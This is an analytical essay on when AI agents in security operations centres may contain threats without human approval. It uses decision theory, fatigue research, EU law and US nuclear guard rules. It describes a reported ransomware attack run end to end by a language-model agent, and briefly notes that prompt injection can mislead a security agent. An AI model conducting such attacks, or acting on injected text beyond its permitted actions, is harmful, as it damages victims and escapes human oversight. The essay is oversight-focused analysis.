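The survey concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous AI decisions in security-critical SOC work. Of its 87 core studies, only nine used alerts from a real SOC or examined a system in service, while 65 used public test data and 13 used simulations or very limited data. Only one study tested its method in more than one environment, which matters because software can learn patterns specific to a single company. For example, if one computer in the training data always belonged to the company's own testers, the software may learn to ignore any computer like it.

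This gap in the evidence does not prove that autonomous agents fail, or rule out narrow automatic actions such as isolating one laptop. The survey also does not compare an agent with a sleepy analyst, who may be the only alternative at 4 a.m.

The strongest argument for acting sooner is that attackers are using agents too. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it called the first documented ransomware operation that a language model had run end to end. Sysdig named the attacker JadePuffer. According to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, the agent broke in through a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and moved on to a server that held the victim's database. It ran more than 600 pieces of attack code. When one of them failed, the agent read the error message and ran a corrected version 31 seconds later.

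Paganini (2026) writes in *JADEPUFFER* that the attack ran without a human at the keyboard, but Sysdig's Michael Clark told CyberScoop that someone had set up the servers behind it and chosen the victim. The agent also used a database password that must have come from an earlier break-in. Scholes (2026) reports in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* a colleague's view that the person behind the attack looked unskilled, having stored no decryption keys and given no bitcoin address for the ransom. Without the keys, paying the ransom would not bring the victim's data back.

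A single case from a company that sells protection cannot show how common such attacks are. The 31 seconds is how long the attacking agent took to correct a mistake, not how long defenders had between the break-in and the encryption. It still shows that removing one attack tool at a time may gain the defender less than a minute. The defender can instead cut off the server or account the agent depends on, which takes one decision rather than 600. The speed of such attacks is therefore a good reason to let software take the first containment step, but a weaker reason to let it run the whole response.

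### Letting a machine take authority

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese engineer, has long argued that humans should not always have the final say. Inagaki (1995), in *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, used probability to show that insisting on human control in every case is unwise. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, lists three traditional ways to divide work between people and machines: give each job to whichever does it better, automate everything possible, or choose the cheapest arrangement. A designer can settle all of these in advance, but Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, argue that the division has to change with the situation.

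*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) gives the fullest version of the argument, using the example of a driver who does nothing when the vehicle ahead brakes hard. The car's computer can either warn the driver or brake by itself, but only if it judges both that the situation is dangerous and that the driver isn't responding.

As an invented example, suppose the computer recognises 95% of dangerous situations and correctly detects 98% of drivers who aren't braking, and drivers react in time to 60% of warnings. Automatic braking would prevent 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%, of the accidents. A warning would prevent 60% of those, or about 56% of the total. Acting always prevents at least as many accidents as warning, because a warning also depends on the driver reacting in time.

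Both designs respond to harmless situations equally often, but a false warning annoys the driver, while braking for no reason may cause a rear-end collision. The computer could reduce these errors by collecting evidence for longer before it judges. This suits automatic braking better than warnings, since a late warning leaves the driver too little time to react.

The argument also applies to a SOC, but an analyst's response is harder to detect than a driver's braking. Security software can detect whether an analyst has opened an alert, but it may not detect that she is on the phone to the IT department about it, or that she is watching the intruder to find out which other accounts he controls. It could then interrupt a response that was already working. A button marked "I am dealing with this" would help, provided the signal expired after a few minutes.

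Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a driver who is about to do something dangerous, such as changing lanes in front of a faster car. The computer can block the manoeuvre, which they call hard protection, or make the steering wheel harder to turn, which they call soft protection. A SOC could use both when a tired analyst tries to release a contained laptop too early. Soft protection might require her to type a reason, while hard protection would keep the laptop offline until a colleague agreed to release it.

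### Calculating when to act

Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz worked out a general rule for a much less dangerous problem. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and guessed whether she wanted to schedule a meeting. It could do nothing, ask her, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

Horvitz based the choice on expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The program might act or not, and the user might want help or not, which gives four outcomes. Acting is better than doing nothing once the probability that the user wants help passes a threshold.

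In a security version, p is the probability that the attack is real, C is the cost of containing something harmless, and L is the loss if a real attack is not contained. Suppose for now that containing a real attack costs nothing. The expected cost is then (1 − p)C for acting and pL for doing nothing, so the software should act if p is greater than C/(C + L). If a wrong containment costs €20,000 and an uncontained attack costs €100,000, the threshold is one in six, or about 17%.

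#### Adding a person who can be wrong

Asking an analyst is worthwhile only if her answer is better than the software's guess by enough to justify the wait. Three more quantities describe this:

- f is the chance that she approves containment when the alarm is false.
- m is the chance that she misses a real attack, either by refusing containment or by not answering.
- D is the damage that a real attack does while the software waits for her approval.

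If the alarm is false, asking leads to a wrong containment only when she approves it, which contributes (1 − p)fC to the expected cost of asking. If the attack is real, she either approves containment after damage D or misses the attack, in which case the company suffers the full loss L. These two outcomes add p[(1 − m)D + mL] to the expected cost.

The software should act at once if this is cheaper than asking, which means that (1 − p)C is less than (1 − p)fC + p[(1 − m)D + mL]. Moving the terms with C to one side gives the rule:

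(1 − p)(1 − f)C < p[(1 − m)D + mL]

The left side is the harm avoided by asking, because the analyst would prevent wrong containments, and the right side is the harm from delay and missed attacks when the agent asks.

If nobody answers, m is 1 and f is 0, so the rule reduces to the earlier threshold, (1 − p)C < pL.

#### An invented example

Suppose an agent estimates a 60% chance that an intruder is on a server, and the full loss from an attack would be €100,000. A rested analyst answers quickly, so waiting for her costs €1,000. She misses 5% of real attacks and approves containment for 10% of false alarms. When she is tired, waiting costs €20,000, and she misses 40% of real attacks and approves containment for 30% of false alarms. Containing the server by mistake costs €20,000 if it runs a distributor's order system, and €1 million if a hospital uses it to treat patients.

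| Server and analyst | What asking saves | What asking costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order server, rested analyst | €7,200 | €3,570 | Ask |
| Order server, tired analyst | €5,600 | €31,200 | Act |
| Clinical server, rested analyst | €360,000 | €3,570 | Ask |
| Clinical server, tired analyst | €280,000 | €31,200 | Ask |

Fatigue changes the decision only for the order server. With these numbers, the software should act even when the analyst is rested if a wrong containment costs less than about €9,900, as it would for most office laptops. If it costs more than about €111,000, the software should ask even when she is tired. Her fatigue matters only between those two amounts, so a company that lists the cost of disconnecting each machine may find that it matters for few of them.

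#### The cost of containing a real attack

The rule leaves out the cost of containing a real attack. Disconnecting the order server stops it from taking orders, whether or not an intruder is there. If this costs K, acting at once adds pmK to the expected cost compared with asking, because the software also contains real attacks that the analyst would have missed. When the analyst is tired and K is €20,000, including this cost raises the left side from €5,600 to €10,400, but the software should still act.

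For the clinical server, leaving out the cost of a correct containment is a serious omission. If disconnecting the server costs €1 million and the attack would cost only €100,000, nobody should disconnect it, even if the attack is certainly real. But a hospital would probably lose far more than €100,000 to ransomware. If the full loss is €2 million and the rule includes the cost of a correct containment, the two sides of the rule are €520,000 and €487,200 for a tired analyst, so the software should still ask, but by a small margin.

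### Calling a second person

Instead of asking the tired analyst, the software could ask a rested colleague, who might decide alone or together with her. The table uses the €2 million loss and includes the cost of containing a real attack. It assumes that the colleague makes as few mistakes as the rested analyst in the example, that the two people judge independently, and that the wait costs €20,000 in each case.

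| Who decides about the clinical server | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Software acts at once | €1,000,000 |
| Tired analyst alone | €967,000 |
| Both people must approve | €877,000 |
| Either person may approve | €772,000 |
| Rested colleague alone | €681,000 |

The best choice is for the tired analyst to hand the decision over completely to a colleague. If both must approve a containment, she can block one that the colleague rightly wants, and if either may approve, she can order one that the colleague would have refused. She should still tell the colleague what she knows, for instance that the IT department is working on the server that night.

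The colleague may also take longer to answer, but with these numbers she remains the better choice until the extra delay adds about €500,000 in damage. That allows time for a phone call, and perhaps for someone at home to wake up fully.

A second opinion is worth more when it is independent. A colleague who hears "the agent and I both think this is real" may simply agree, so the system should withhold the first analyst's opinion until the colleague has recorded her own. The system should also call her rarely, or she may come to treat a call about the clinical server like just another call about a laptop.

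Somebody also has to decide what happens if the second person doesn't respond. One of Horvitz's design principles is that an uncertain program should do less, but do it correctly. LookOut followed this principle by showing a whole week of the calendar when it couldn't identify the day of a meeting. For the clinical server, the equivalent is blocking the suspicious account or one type of connection and leaving the rest running. If that costs €5,000 when the alarm is false, the software can do it immediately, then keep calling people about the larger step.

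### Where the rule can go wrong

#### Unreliable numbers

The decision depends on p, the probability that an alarm is real, and the agent's estimate of p can be wrong. For the order server, the agent should act when p is above 75% if the analyst is rested, or above 21% if the analyst is tired. If the agent estimates 60% at night, when the analyst is tired, acting is still the right decision as long as the true probability is above 21%. But if only one in 20 of its "60%" alarms were real, asking would save €13,300 and cost €2,600, so the agent should ask even when the analyst is tired.

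A company can check this by collecting the alarms that its agent rated at about 60% and counting how many were real. The count relies on correct verdicts about those alarms. The survey warns that labels from tired analysts may contain the same errors that AI is supposed to correct, so someone rested should review a sample of the verdicts.

The analyst's error rates are just as uncertain. Rested analysts might do no better than the rested participants in Smith and colleagues' sonar experiment, who accepted 27% of wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of correct ones. In that case, asking a rested analyst about the order server would save €5,840 and cost €12,480, so the software should act even during the day. The example also assumes that fatigue greatly increases these errors, which the experiment did not clearly find. Without that effect, the main reason to treat night and day differently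 would be how much longer a tired analyst takes to answer.

The rule gives a perverse result when an analyst approves everything. In that case f is 1 and the left side is zero, so under the rule the software should always act, even on the clinical server. The arithmetic is correct, since asking her prevents no mistakes and only adds delay. But the rule compares only two options, and sometimes both are bad. A hospital in this position should find a better reviewer rather than let the agent shut down the server.

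#### Attackers who know the rule

An attacker could provoke the agent at night, when it has more freedom to act, much as Enriquez provoked Defender. If the attacker makes 20 healthy servers look infected, the agent may find each €20,000 containment worthwhile when it considers them separately, even though together they cost €400,000. The 60% estimate came from ordinary alarms, so it doesn't hold when someone is deliberately producing false ones. The agent should recalculate that estimate when many alarms arrive together.

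The attacker can also lower p. The survey finds that few researchers test alert-screening software against attackers who adapt to it. One system that was tested this way, R-CAID, scored 0.99 against ordinary attacks and 0.94 against attackers who knew how it worked, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But R-CAID analyses records of what programs do on a computer, and a language model that reads text written by the attacker may be much easier to mislead.

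Prompt injection is especially dangerous if one agent both estimates the probability and decides what it may do. A safer design has a separate, simple program that doesn't read logs decide what the agent may do. The program would hold a list of permitted actions and spending limits, and refuse anything else, whatever probability the agent estimated. An intruder who fooled the agent could then misuse only the actions on the list.

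#### Harms without a price

The hardest part of setting the €1 million figure for the clinical server is valuing harm to patients. A hospital can estimate its lost income and overtime, but it cannot put a price on a delayed cancer treatment. If it leaves such harm out, C is too low and the software acts too readily. Choosing an enormous number would in effect ban the action, and an explicit ban would be more honest.

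The rule also adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. Containing the clinical server on a false alarm harms patients, while a successful attack may harm mainly the hospital's finances or, if it stops treatment, the same patients for longer. Two hospitals with identical machines could reasonably choose differently. The calculation works best for actions whose harm is mostly lost money and time. For the rest, managers should decide beforehand which actions always need a human decision, so that a tired analyst doesn't have to weigh harm to patients against financial loss.

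### Approval by habit and loss of skill

A person who supervises a machine that is nearly always right has little reason to check it. If 99% of an agent's requests are correct, an analyst who approves them all without reading them is right 99% of the time. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for accepting a machine's advice without checking it enough. Inagaki and colleagues describe the same danger in cars as over-trust and complacency, which can leave the driver unprepared when the machine hands back control.

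The wargames show how hard it is to tell earned trust from carelessness. At first the defenders checked every alert that CyberAlly flagged, and later they stepped in only when they thought it necessary. Mohsin and colleagues regard this as trust that the assistant had earned. They may be right, but defenders who had grown careless would have behaved the same way. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to plant wrong recommendations late in the exercise and count how many the defenders caught.

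The sonar experiment came closer to such a test because its software did make mistakes. Tiredness did not make the participants approve everything, but the software was wrong often enough to keep them suspicious, and an agent that errs once a week may not do that.

Managers who reward speed can unintentionally encourage careless approval. The survey proposes measuring an AI tool by how many times faster it makes an investigation, including the time the analyst spends checking the result. Suppose an investigation takes 30 minutes by hand and 20 with an agent, ten of which are spent checking. The work is then 1.5 times as fast. If the analyst skips the checking, it takes ten minutes and appears three times as fast. A company that rewards speed should therefore also count the planted errors its analysts catch.

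An agent can make its requests easier to check by giving the analyst something specific to verify. When it asks to isolate a server, it could show the two strongest pieces of evidence for an attack and the best innocent explanation, with links to the original logs, instead of just asking for a yes or no. The links also help the analyst catch hallucinations, because a login that never happened has no log entry.

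Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Analysts learn to recognise attacks partly by sorting routine alerts, which is the work companies most want to give to agents. Analysts who practise less may miss more of the attacks that the agent passes to them. Under the decision rule, a higher m means the agent should act alone more often, which leaves analysts with even less practice.

The survey describes a trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot in which 149 novices worked about 26% faster and 7% more accurately with the assistant. Microsoft ran the trial itself, and the participants knew whether they had the assistant. The result suggests that novices benefit while they have the assistant, but it doesn't show how they would manage on a night when the assistant failed.

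In the other experiment, by Cohen and colleagues, two analysts and an AI system classified messages from hacker forums and learned from each other's answers. According to Mohsin and colleagues, classification accuracy and the analysts' understanding of the threats both improved over time. The analysts had to form their own opinions and compare them with the machine's, rather than just press "approve". Two people are far too few to predict results in an ordinary SOC, but the arrangement is easy to copy.

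The distributor could have its agent withhold its verdict on one alert in 20 until the analyst has recorded her own. At 90 alerts an hour, that would be about 40 in a nine-hour shift, so the distributor might have to choose fewer or simpler alerts. It would also have to plant some simulated attacks among them, because real ones are rare. The analyst would keep in practice, and the distributor would learn how often she misses attacks and approves false alarms, by day and by night. If her night answers were as good and as quick as her daytime ones, it would have no reason to give the agent more freedom at night.

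## Laws and official guidance that require a human decision

Some rules require a human to make the decision, regardless of how the distributor weighs delay against mistakes. Others require the employer to keep that person fit to decide.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places many of its duties on "high-risk" systems, a category that depends largely on a system's purpose. Under the current wording of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override or reverse what it does, and stop it in a safe state.

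A safe state can be hard to define for a security system. If a guard stops a face-recognition gate, a gate that stays shut may trap people during a fire, but one that opens lets anyone walk in. The designer could let people out freely while keeping the gate locked from the outside.

For most high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a human to approve each action. A system that acts first and reports afterwards could comply if someone can follow what it does and undo it. But the article does not cover how long the overseer has been awake, how many systems she watches, or what should happen if she leaves her desk. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator might read "support" to include relief for someone who is exhausted, but this is not explicit in the Act.

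#### Security software that the Act leaves out

Article 14 will not apply to most of the software in a SOC. The high-risk list includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes", according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy. A water company could therefore let software like Defender isolate a server without triggering Article 14 on this ground. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classes an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk because it has a direct safety function.

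Harder cases will depend on the word "solely". McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* summarises draft guidelines that list six safety functions, including preventing physical harm and supervising another system that performs a safety function. A water company's AI agent would probably be high-risk if it looked for intruders and also stopped a pump when it detected possible tampering with the water. An agent that only cut network connections probably would not be high-risk, even if cutting the wrong one stopped the same pump.

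The exemption therefore depends on what the software is for, not on how much damage a mistake could do. The EU's 2026 amendment makes the provider's own description more important. Under its recitals, published on EUR-Lex, the provider determines whether a system is intended to protect health, safety or property. This part of the list does not cover food, so the distributor's cold stores are outside it in any case.

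#### Two people for a face match

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the organisation takes any action or decision based on it. The rule does not cover a camera that only checks whether a badge holder is who he claims to be, and it would not cover gun detection like Kenwood's, which looks for objects.

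Recital 73 (also in the copy from Mishcon de Reya) allows the two people to come from different organisations and to include the system's operator. A small site could therefore pair its night guard with someone in an outside control room. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border control and asylum work from the requirement on the grounds that two checks would be disproportionate.

If the second person does not answer, the organisation is not allowed to act on the match. Read literally, the rule forbids even a small fallback, such as locking a door for a minute. The errors caused by exhausted reviewers would therefore mostly be missed matches. The table shows this using the error rates from the invented server example.

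| Who checks the match | Real matches confirmed | False matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One rested person | 95% | 10% |
| One tired person | 60% | 30% |
| Two rested people | 90% | 1% |
| One rested and one tired person | 57% | 3% |
| Two tired people | 36% | 9% |

Two tired people confirm slightly fewer false matches than one rested person, but they miss nearly two thirds of the real ones. So the rule protects a wrongly identified visitor better than it protects the building. The figures are based on the assumption that the reviewers err independently, but two guards looking at the same blurred picture may make the same mistake.

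#### Later start dates

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation postponing them came into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used for biometrics and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The National Law Review lists critical infrastructure and law enforcement under the 2027 date.

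### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and it has no exemption for cybersecurity software. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

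Whether a locked account falls under Article 22 depends on what the person loses. If Defender disconnects the clerk's laptop at 4 a.m. and a colleague restores it at 6:30, the effect is probably too small for the article to apply. A courier who is paid per delivery and loses her account for five days has a much stronger case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

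That ruling matters for any company that relies on an analyst's click to show that a human decided. A December 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about the German credit agency Schufa matters for the same companies. The court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An analyst who approves every containment an agent proposes, whether from exhaustion or habit, may be in the same position as that lender.

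Being barred from a building can have serious immediate effects. A worker turned away at the start of a shift may lose a day's pay, and a tenant may be left in the street at night. Article 22 sets stricter rules if the gate identifies people by their faces. It then permits a solely automated decision only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and the organisation must also protect the person's rights.

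The GDPR does not require the human reviewer to be on duty when the machine acts. Organisations normally have up to a month to respond to a request under Article 22, so a company could contain an account at 4 a.m. and have a rested colleague review the decision at 9 a.m. Someone locked out by an automatic gate on a winter night cannot wait that long, so the gate needs an intercom to a control room where somebody is awake.

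### Limits on measuring an operator's fatigue

A company must detect an operator's fatigue before it can relieve her. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* describes critics who doubt the science behind these systems and point to the unequal power between employers and workers.

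The ban on emotion recognition does not cover fatigue detection. *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, on ai-act-law.eu, excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the Act's definition of emotion recognition, and gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. But the same sensors may also be used to detect emotions. If the control-room assistant that Szabó and Jóvér propose used its readings to infer that an operator was angry, that would be emotion recognition, and the employer would have to rely on the safety exception.

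A fatigue detector may still be high-risk, because the Act's list includes AI that monitors workers' performance or allocates tasks based on their behaviour. Software that took decisions away from an analyst when it detected drooping eyelids could fit that description. If so, the software itself would need human oversight from December 2027.

The GDPR adds limits that apply now. Heart-rate readings used to judge fitness for work are probably health data, so an employer may process them only under a specific exception. Consent is a weak basis because an employee may not feel free to refuse. The employer must also collect no more data than it needs. If the monitoring is likely to put employees' rights at high risk, the employer must assess its impact beforehand. National employment law may add conditions. The distributor's shift timetable would be much easier to justify than heart-rate readings.

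### Industrial plants

The AI Act's exemption does not settle how far a security agent should be allowed to affect machinery. Nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, give advice on using AI with machinery in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical things, including building management, fire control and electronic door locks. The guidance is voluntary and addresses operators of critical infrastructure, but its definition of operational technology also fits the distributor's refrigeration controls.

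CISA and its partners hold humans ultimately responsible for functional safety, meaning the prevention of physical harm to people and property. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants, partly because the models can invent facts. They also advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. If AI changes how equipment runs, they recommend using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the equipment's state as triggers for involving a human.

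The guidance warns that AI can itself overload operators with false alarms, which can distract them and lead to further human error. In a fictional example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and requires that false alarms be rare and informative enough to prevent operator fatigue. The agencies also recommend training staff to check the AI against other instruments or their own senses, so that they can still run the plant if the AI fails.

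When the AI fails, the plant should return to manual control or traditional automation. Manual control needs an alert person, so traditional automation may be the only option when the operator is too fatigued. Many plants already have safety systems that shut equipment down without human approval when pressure or temperature passes a fixed limit. Engineers take responsibility beforehand by choosing the limits and testing the shutdown. If a simpler device can do the job more predictably, operator fatigue is a poor reason to give an AI agent the power to shut equipment down.

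The guidance is less clear about an agent that only defends the network. It gives autonomous defence of both office and industrial systems as an example at the business-network level. Yet disconnecting a network can leave operators unable to see what their equipment is doing. A plant should therefore treat disconnection as a safety decision until it has confirmed by testing that the equipment runs safely without the connection.

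### Guards at US nuclear plants

US nuclear rules address fatigue most directly, by limiting working hours. Part 26 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations covers armed officers, alarm station operators, response team leaders and watchmen, according to *§ 26.4 FFD program applicability to categories of individuals* in the eCFR, the US government's online text of federal regulations (FFD stands for fitness for duty). Three Mile Island Alert's *NRC seeks to keep nuclear plant guards in Pa. more alert* quotes Edward McGaffigan, then a commissioner, who justified the special treatment of guards because they carry loaded weapons and may have to make life-or-death decisions at any point in a shift.

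The eCFR's *§ 26.205 Work hours* sets the main limits:

- **Hours:** at most 16 in any 24-hour period, 26 in any 48 hours and 72 in any seven days.
- **Breaks:** at least ten hours between shifts, or eight when a crew is changing schedule, and a 34-hour break in any nine-day period.
- **Days off:** an average of three a week for guards on 12-hour shifts, compared with 2.5 for reactor operators and two for maintenance staff.

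Instead of counting days off, a plant may keep each person to an average of 54 hours a week over up to six weeks.

#### How the limits came about

According to the watchdog group POGO, guards at nuclear plants were working 60 to 72 hours a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded with its first order on guard fatigue. POGO's *Letter to NRC Chairman Dale Klein* (2007) cites a guard who reported having to work 19 hours straight. POGO also complained that the order's method of averaging hours let plants get around its limits.

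Ninety-one security officers endorsed a petition to reduce the three days off to 2.5 or two (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2011). The commission added the alternative of a 54-hour weekly average that year. An average still allows very long weeks, since three weeks of 72 hours followed by three of 36 average 54.

The rules also loosen during the first 60 days of an increased threat, when plants need not meet the days-off or average-hours requirements for guards. The daily and weekly limits still apply, but a guard could work 72 hours a week, the top of the range that led to the first order, for two months.

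#### When a guard is unfit

The eCFR's *§ 26.211 Fatigue assessments* forbids a plant to conclude that a person is not impaired by fatigue solely because their hours and breaks meet the limits. For the distributor's analyst, three nine-hour nights would be well within those limits, but she could still be too tired to judge an alarm.

If a guard seems drowsy on duty, a trained supervisor other than the person who noticed the problem must assess him face to face. The assessment must consider acute fatigue, cumulative fatigue and the body clock. The plant may ask only for the personal information it needs to judge those factors, a restriction similar to the GDPR's limit on collecting data.

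Plants can waive the hour limits, but the eCFR's *§ 26.207 Waivers and exceptions* requires a manager to determine that the waiver is necessary for safety or site security. A supervisor must also assess the person no more than four hours before the extra work begins, considering at least the past 14 days of work. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue*, if one guard is working a second shift under a waiver and another has come in on his day off, the guard on the waiver should go home when the plant no longer needs the extra post.

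If a guard on a waiver declares that he is too tired to work safely, the eCFR's *§ 26.209 Self-declarations* requires the plant to take him off duty immediately, unless another rule requires him to stay until relieved. In that case, the plant must immediately act to relieve him. An unfit guard may therefore remain at the post for a while because the rules require someone there.

The work-hour limits do not apply during a declared plant emergency. After a hurricane, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may also refrain from enforcing them until enough relief staff can reach the site, typically within 72 hours of the emergency's end.

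The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes a further exception of up to 60 days, with alternative fatigue controls, when events such as storms or epidemics force staff to stay on site. It would also let more plants assess fatigue by video, with a trained person in the room. Plants would no longer send the commission annual fatigue reports but would still keep the records for inspectors. The comment period closed on 27 July.

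A separate proposal from May 2026 links fitness rules to how much a reactor depends on people. According to Pillsbury's *NRC Fitness for Duty Requirements*, operators of some very small reactors could design their own fitness programmes. They could qualify, for example, by showing that the reactor would stay within a set radiation limit after an accident without operator action. This makes sense for accidents, but a reactor that shuts down safely by itself may still need an alert guard to deal with an intruder.

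### Whether an exhausted overseer makes the duty empty

The rules differ most in what happens when nobody fit is available.

| Rule | What humans must do | If no fit human is available |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 in general | Be able to monitor, override and stop the system | No fallback |
| AI Act, remote biometric matches | Two people confirm each match | Nobody may act on the match |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Review certain automated decisions on request | The review can wait, normally for up to a month |
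| Guidance on industrial AI | Take responsibility for safety and join in critical decisions | Traditional automation takes over |
| US nuclear rules | Keep within hour limits and stop work if unfit | A relief guard takes over, but the tired one may have to stay until then |

A common objection is that a duty to oversee a machine means nothing if the overseer cannot do it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, argues that the most capable systems are the hardest to supervise because people trust them more, and that Article 14 neither acknowledges nor addresses this. The current text of Article 14 does name automation bias, but it says only that overseers should be able to stay aware of it. This is a weak safeguard on a night shift, when people judge their own performance poorly.

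The objection is strongest against Article 14's general duty, because when a system acts by itself, the overseer's power to reverse the action protects nobody while she is asleep. The objection is weaker against the two-person rule, because nobody can act against the person the camera has identified while a reviewer is asleep. Under the GDPR, the company can choose a reviewer who has slept.

Hour limits alone will not make guards' oversight of face matches effective if guards, even when rested, accept as many wrong suggestions as the rested participants in the sonar experiment did.

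A legal duty can still change what a company does before a night shift begins. If a regulator can ask why one analyst was responsible for 90 alerts an hour on her third night, the company has a reason to hire a second analyst. The regulator needs evidence to enforce the duty, such as the records of hours, waivers and assessments that nuclear plants keep. It could also require companies to plant false matches in the last hour of a night shift and count how many the reviewers reject.
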